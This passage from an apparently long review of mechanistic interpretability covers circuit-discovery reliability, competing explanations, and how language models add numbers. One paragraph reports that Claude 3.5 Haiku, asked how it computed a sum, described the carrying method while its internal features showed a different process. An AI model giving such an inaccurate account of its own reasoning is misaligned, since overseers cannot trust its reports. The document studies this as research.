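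This makes the result on word frequency much more convincing, although two rules learned by a tiny network are probably easier to separate than two competing mechanisms in a pretrained model. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so it would miss differences in the token positions where an edge matters.

A smaller replication on verb agreement gave similar results. Edges from one band were 94–99% as useful on the other bands as on their own, and only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable own-band advantage, which was 1.9 percentage points. Rare words did not have larger circuits in this replication, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

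These comparisons are all within single models, but they limit what a comparison between models can show. Two runs on the same set of words in Pythia-1.4B agreed on 38.5% of their edges. If someone matched the heads of two separately trained models and found 38% overlap, the models would look as similar to each other as Pythia-1.4B does to itself. Low overlap alone is weak evidence against universality, because different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

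Pooling models of different sizes can also mislead. Across all five models, the share of edges in the strict core correlated at 0.96 with the share of the model that the circuit occupied, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01.

### Explanations that cannot all be true

Researchers can settle on one explanation of a network when others fit just as well. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

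They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, testing two of their 56 formulas for XOR. A set of neurons counted as a match only if changing a gate in the formula and changing the corresponding neurons in the network always led to the same output. Both formulas matched, in 159 different placements altogether.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not yield a unique explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits, up to about four gates, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each gate.

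XOR has only four basic inputs, so the tests are easy to pass, and a realistic task would rule out many of these explanations. But a realistic model also has far more parts to build explanations from. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

An explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network without being the only one. Uniqueness matters more for a claim that two models share an algorithm, because someone who looks for a match among many explanations will often find one. If each model has 100 valid explanations, scattered at random among the same 10,000 possible ones, an average of one will appear on both lists by chance.

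*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for competing circuits in GPT-2 by penalising the reuse of edges. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that always ranked the correct name higher but shared only 96 edges. Across 20 such runs, only 11 of the 7,382 edges used appeared in every run. The paper also proves that such alternatives should exist under fairly mild assumptions, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and many different sets of outputs can have nearly the same sum.

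The paper's results leave some doubt about its claim that these circuits work side by side in the normal model. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the second circuit stops working when the rest of the model is running. The circuits may also have a common core, because the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time using only the 11 edges that overlap.

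A circuit with only three edges scored 86.7% on the test. The edges run from the input through the first MLP and a single attention head to the output. That head is one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, and in this circuit it receives no information that could direct its attention to particular words. It probably spreads its attention the same way whatever the words are, and lowers each name's score according to how often the name appears. "John" appears twice, so its score falls the most. This would pass the test, but it is not how the full model was found to choose names. The test set everything outside the circuit to zero, which is far from how the model normally runs. The result shows that a subgraph can do the task, but it doesn't show that the full model does the task that way.

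### One task label, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also hide several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks on purpose and ran the search once on the mixture. One task was addition. The other was to name the object in a given box after reading a list of objects and the boxes that held them. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
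|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task was nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits. A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's scores that it contained two mechanisms.

The same thing could happen by accident within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for instance with more people or a different sentence structure, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. For the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on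 questions about the eighth.

Overlap again predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. The one-way failures are also ambiguous, since the circuit may lack only a few edges. The seven pairs that transferred neither way are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them, then searching for a circuit in each group. For those seven pairs, the method put the two variants in different groups, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly divided the work between the variants. When prompts were grouped at random, the circuits showed some division in two cases. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

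The number of mechanisms found for a task can depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, and ranked the model's edges by importance for each. Linking subtasks whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more gave about five families. A threshold of 0.4 gave one, and thresholds near 1 gave almost 64. The data don't establish five as the correct number, but the families do seem to reflect something real, since problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from problems with it second, and reversing the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%.

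Circuits mostly transferred when Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts, but often did not when Rai and colleagues changed the prompts' structure or difficulty. A comparison of circuits in two models should therefore use the same prompts for both, or a difference between prompts could be mistaken for a difference between models.

### Circuits that every task needs

Researchers usually ask whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for its task. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for both properties and for whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency.

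Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that a circuit could pass and still reveal little about its task, because other tasks might need the same components. They used two gradient-based methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, name-choosing and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task they calculated

specificity gap = (accuracy lost without the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost without another task's circuit)

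For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered the score on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 points with one method and 5.4 with the other.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 78–89% for heads and MLPs. In a preliminary test on one model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

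Whole MLPs probably account for much of the low specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs, which nearly any task is likely to need. Low specificity is therefore less of a concern for circuits made only of heads. Merullo and colleagues noted that the heads for name-choosing overlap heavily with those for the colours task but hardly at all with those for greater-than. Addition was also an exception in Li and Subramani's study, where removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

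The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If one team studied Llama with one method and another team studied Gemma with the other, they could easily report that the models solve a task differently even if the difference in circuits came only from the methods.

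### What a claim about two models needs

To show that two models compare numbers with the same circuit, a researcher first needs to search for the circuit several times in each model, using fresh prompts each time but the same method and kind of ablation. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, keeping the edges that appear in most runs. The overlap between runs on one model then gives a baseline for comparing the two models.

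The circuits also have to transfer. Within a model, this means testing each circuit edge by edge on new wordings and harder cases. Testing transfer between models is harder, because head 5 in one model doesn't correspond to head 5 in the other. Researchers can match heads by what they do and predict what removing each one will break in the second model. They can also convert activations with a fitted map, as Schiffman did, and check that a scrambled conversion fails.

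Controls have to guard against both false matches and false differences between models. Testing an unrelated task shows whether the shared parts are specific to comparing numbers or are used for everything the models do. Training a second model of the same design from a different seed shows how much two models differ by chance alone. Testing a pair of networks already known to use different mechanisms shows whether the tests could have detected a difference.

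Finally, the researcher needs interventions under which rival algorithms would produce different outputs. Many circuits can give the right answer on ordinary prompts, but fewer will make the same particular mistake when someone reverses one internal signal and leaves the rest alone. If both models make that mistake, coincidence is a poor explanation. To support a claim that the models use different algorithms, the researcher likewise needs interventions that change one model's answers in a way that the other's algorithm would not allow.

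Makou and colleagues knew of no earlier comparison of circuits that combined repeated searches, transfer tests and causal interventions. One reason is that such comparisons require a lot of computation. The 75 circuits in their study took about 736 hours of GPU time, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

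## How far the findings reach in large language models

Small transformers add modulo a prime by turning each number into angles and combining the angles, a process researchers understand in detail. Large language models learn addition from ordinary text, along with everything else, and most of the sums in that text have no modulus. If universality extends to these models, they should combine angles in a similar way.

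Three groups have described how language models add two-digit numbers, and their accounts look different at first. One involves waves, another narrow rules of thumb, and the third parallel paths for the rough size of the answer and its last digit.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on adding every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each number in this range is a single token in all three models.

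To see how GPT-J stores numbers, they ran it on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for waves in the residual stream after the first layer. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. The numbers up to 99 also lay roughly along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves, plus a slower wave of period 100, in one formula:

h_a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

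where h_a is the residual stream at the number a and C is a fitted matrix. With only one wave, the numbers would wind around a line as they grew, which is a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four waves a generalised helix.

Researchers used activation patching to test whether a helix formula captures how GPT-J represents the first number, a, in the sum a + b. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the formula's value for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. At the best layer, the formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result.

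GPT-J stores information about numbers that the helix does not capture. On three other tasks (dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation), the main directions of variation in the activations preserved more of the model's performance than the helix did.

When GPT-J adds a and b, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this procedure with the Clock, the rotation algorithm found in small networks. But they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and they only hypothesise that it uses the trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. The evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix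 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they compute it by rotation.

### Months on a circle

Small networks trained to add modulo a prime learn different waves for each random seed. Training on text instead favours periods that fit the decimal system, because the last digit of a number repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of the same helix in all three of their models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) lists several other studies that found decimal periods in language models. Large models trained on text may therefore resemble one another in the periods they learn more than small networks trained from different seeds do.

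Feucht and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the small networks' algorithm on a task that seems well suited to it. To answer "What month is six months after August?", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not rotate August halfway round a circle, although it represents the months as points on a circle and so could answer that way.

The researchers showed this by copying part of the residual stream between prompts at layer 18. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never made a month more likely. Llama got some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", but in 63% of these cases the copied activations still gave the right sum (here 30), so Llama had added correctly and failed to convert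 the sum to a month.

Llama represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add. Probes detected the circle at the word "August" in every layer. At the last position, where the addition happens, they could not reliably detect it until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete. Someone who compared only the representations of Llama and a small network would have seen a circle in both and inferred the wrong algorithm.

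Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 follows a wave with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

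These neurons also suggest how Llama could perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one quantity through the first weighted sum and the other through the second, so they can multiply the two quantities directly. On ordinary addition problems, though, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both weighted sums. GPT-J has no gates and would need another way to multiply.

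Llama could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, even though small networks learn this task perfectly. Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not generalise beyond this model.

### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a small set of neurons that each apply a narrow rule, rather than with a single procedure. In their account, a neuron might respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range, or when the result leaves a certain remainder, and it raises the logits of all the answers that fit. No rule is precise enough alone, but together they raise the correct answer's logit the most.

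Suppose that, for 36 + 59, one neuron makes answers from 90 to 100 more likely, another does the same for multiples of 5, and a third does so for odd numbers. Only 90, 95 and 100 fit the first two patterns, and 95 is the only odd number among them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark took their choice of models from this earlier work, so the two accounts cannot differ merely because the models do.

### Tracing influence on one prompt

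Researchers at Anthropic reached their account by a different method, without deciding in advance what to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph. This graph shows how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt.

Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the MLPs in every layer of the model. The features do not reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

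With so much held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is easy to calculate:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (combined weight of the direct routes from s to t)

A direct route passes through no other feature. If feature s has an activation of 4 and the combined weight is 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of feature t. The total input to t is the sum of all the influences on it, including those from error nodes, and t becomes active if this total exceeds a threshold.

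The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains a path for the rough size of the sum and a path for its last digit:

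| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | one is near 36, the other near 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. The closest one to 92 is 95. The simplified table leaves out a path of intermediate precision.

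Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle row lookup-table features, and they have an argument for why the model needs them. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so on the prompt x + y it has the form u(x) + v(y), apart from a constant. It follows that

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. Now suppose that a feature fires for every sum equal to 5 and has a threshold of zero. Both inputs on the left must be positive, so at least one on the right must be positive as well, and the feature will also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers. It can detect one particular combination, and later features can collect the combinations that share an answer.

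The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values, and found that the paths can be disturbed separately. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the rough estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features on the input numbers left the last-digit path alone. The particular digits in the model's answers are weaker evidence, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against making too much of them. With the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, which would fit adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, and 6 + 6 ends in 2.

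When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schoolbooks teach this method, but it was not the one the model had used, because the graph for the longer conversation contained the same features as before.

The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a written sum. In a list of academic references, it fires where the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Swapping in the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The same feature fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation that began at minute 6 will end. Llama's 28 neurons are similarly active on sums, months and hours. Each model therefore uses one mechanism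 for several kinds of problem, although the researchers found the two mechanisms in quite different ways.

### Where the three accounts meet

The waves on the helix do much the same work as Haiku's two paths. Suppose that the wave for each period T scores a candidate answer c to 36 + 59 by cos(2π(c − 95)/T), and that all four periods count equally:

| Answer c | 85 | 92 | 94 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
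| T = 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| T = 10 | 1 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 1 |
| T = 100 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Sum | 3.81 | −1.14 | 1.12 | 4 |

The three short periods give the maximum score to every answer that ends in 5, so they act as the last-digit path. The period of 100 gives 92 nearly the same score as 95 but gives 85 a lower one, so it acts as the rough-size path. A neuron that fires only near the peak of one of these waves is also a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. It is a rule about ranges if the period is 100 and about last digits if the period is 10.

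Ameisen and colleagues themselves consider their results broadly in agreement with the heuristics account, and say that some of their important features look like the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. But other important features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and waves do not describe these. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits to GPT-J's neurons kept about 75% of the performance that the real values gave, so GPT-J may also use something besides waves.

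In all three accounts, the model computes several partial answers at once and combines them near the end. Whether to call this an algorithm or a bag of heuristics depends largely on the level of description, as with the small networks. The shared principle could still have been wrong, for example if the model had added numbers by their positions along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark report preliminary evidence that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added this way, because its linear representation of numbers is noisy.

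This is reasonable support for weak universality in addition, but only for short sums in a few models. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the individual heads and neurons only in GPT-J. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in two Anthropic models, Haiku and a small 18-layer model. Gemma-2-9B receives numbers one digit at a time, so it must need extra steps to combine the digits. Longer problems may also involve other mechanisms. *The Shape of Addition*, which studies sums of more than two numbers, describes the carry as a continuous quantity in the residual stream and traces mistakes to noise when that quantity is converted to a discrete digit.

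### What attribution graphs leave out

Addition is one of the successes of attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the transcoder's features are incomplete. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran that smaller model with its MLPs replaced and no error correction, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, since they used only prompts where the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

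Error correction makes the outputs match by putting the unexplained part into error nodes, which have no interpretation. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the words of the prompt through features, and the other 39% started in error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of the influence ran from the prompt through features in GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Training the transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs, so the computing required limits how many models anyone can compare in this way.

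A matching output also does not guarantee a matching mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the corrected replacement and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the discrepancies grew with each further layer. The cross-layer transcoder can also shorten a computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, an ordinary transcoder at each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides the intermediate steps if the model really does build up the signal step by step.

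Omitting attention patterns is a more serious problem for the circuits in this field's best-known examples. A graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. In an induction head, choosing where to attend is the main part of the computation. Given "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage and Ada", a graph could show "Lovelace" moving from the second position to the last, but not the match between the two copies of "Ada" that made the head attend there. The name-choosing circuit has the same problem, because its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Draye and colleagues also hold attention fixed and list tracing it as an important next step.

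Finally, a graph describes only one prompt. To find a more general algorithm, Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features, which are the same on every prompt. Most of the largest weights were hard to interpret, and many had no effect because they connect features that are never active together. The weights became interpretable when the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. The resulting map for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, and most of its connections make sense as steps in addition. But this worked because the researchers could list every two-digit sum, and nobody can list every case of a task like writing a poem or refusing a request.

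Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the poems they examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before starting the line that would end with it. The model may plan only half the time, or its transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words. The same doubt would apply if a graph for another model showed no such planning, which complicates comparisons between models.

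### An early test at 70 billion parameters

Researchers had encountered the gap between explaining a model's behavior on a few prompts and finding a general algorithm before attribution graphs existed. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. They examined how the model outputs the correct letter for a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer.

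The standard tools, including activation patching, worked at this size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter. It was harder to work out what these components compute on prompts other than the original ones. Some heads seemed to track an answer's position in the list, so that the third option leads to "C". But when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels, position explained only part of what the heads did.

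### Models trained to be readable

Another response is to train models whose circuits are simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the model for each of several simple tasks and obtained small circuits whose neurons often matched natural concepts and whose connections people could follow.

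For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but made the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than GPT-2 small has.

These circuits are also only indirect evidence about universality. A sparse model can show that a readable way of doing a task exists, as the handwritten curve detectors did for vision. But ordinary models may do the task differently, because training for few connections could have favoured a different algorithm. Gao and colleagues report preliminary work on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

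### What practitioners now expect

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, wrote in 2025 that their most consistent finding was how complex the model's mechanisms are, even on simple prompts. They called their method a stepping stone and doubted that cross-layer transcoders would be the best tool in the long run. They also warned that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, though they thought that work on the method's known limitations could solve this problem.

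Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned to what Nanda calls a more pragmatic vision of interpretability. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes choosing problems that matter for the safety of current models and measuring progress on tasks with testable results. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in the field, including this pragmatic approach and the pursuit of complete understanding.

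Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the curve circuit and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, is far more optimistic. In an October 2026 essay, he claims that most neurons in large language models have one central meaning and that researchers gave up on reading them too early. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the main figures. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimated that about 90% of the halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Models with trillions of parameters gave similar results.

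Cammarata now thinks that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Language models have similar neurons. One fired on the letters "pr", strings of encoded text and some Bengali. The decoded text and the translated Bengali also contained "pr" words.

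Cammarata expects this work to get easier as models grow, because neurons in larger models are more specialised and each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean. The results on addition offer some support. In Llama, 28 neurons with clear periods account for most of what one layer contributes to addition, and Feucht and colleagues found them without a transcoder.

The figures call for some caution. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI had explained only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. But thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. Finding a theme that fits a neuron's known examples is also easier than predicting what else will activate it, so tests like the one with the snail's shell are more convincing than the percentages.

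Nanda objects, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Chris Olah has raised a more basic doubt, suggesting that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

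Even if Cammarata is right about single models, the readable neurons in one model may not appear in another. Few neurons matched even between copies of GPT-2 trained with different random seeds. Someone who had labelled every neuron in one model might still have to start again with the next, and then work out whether the two sets of neurons carry out the same steps.
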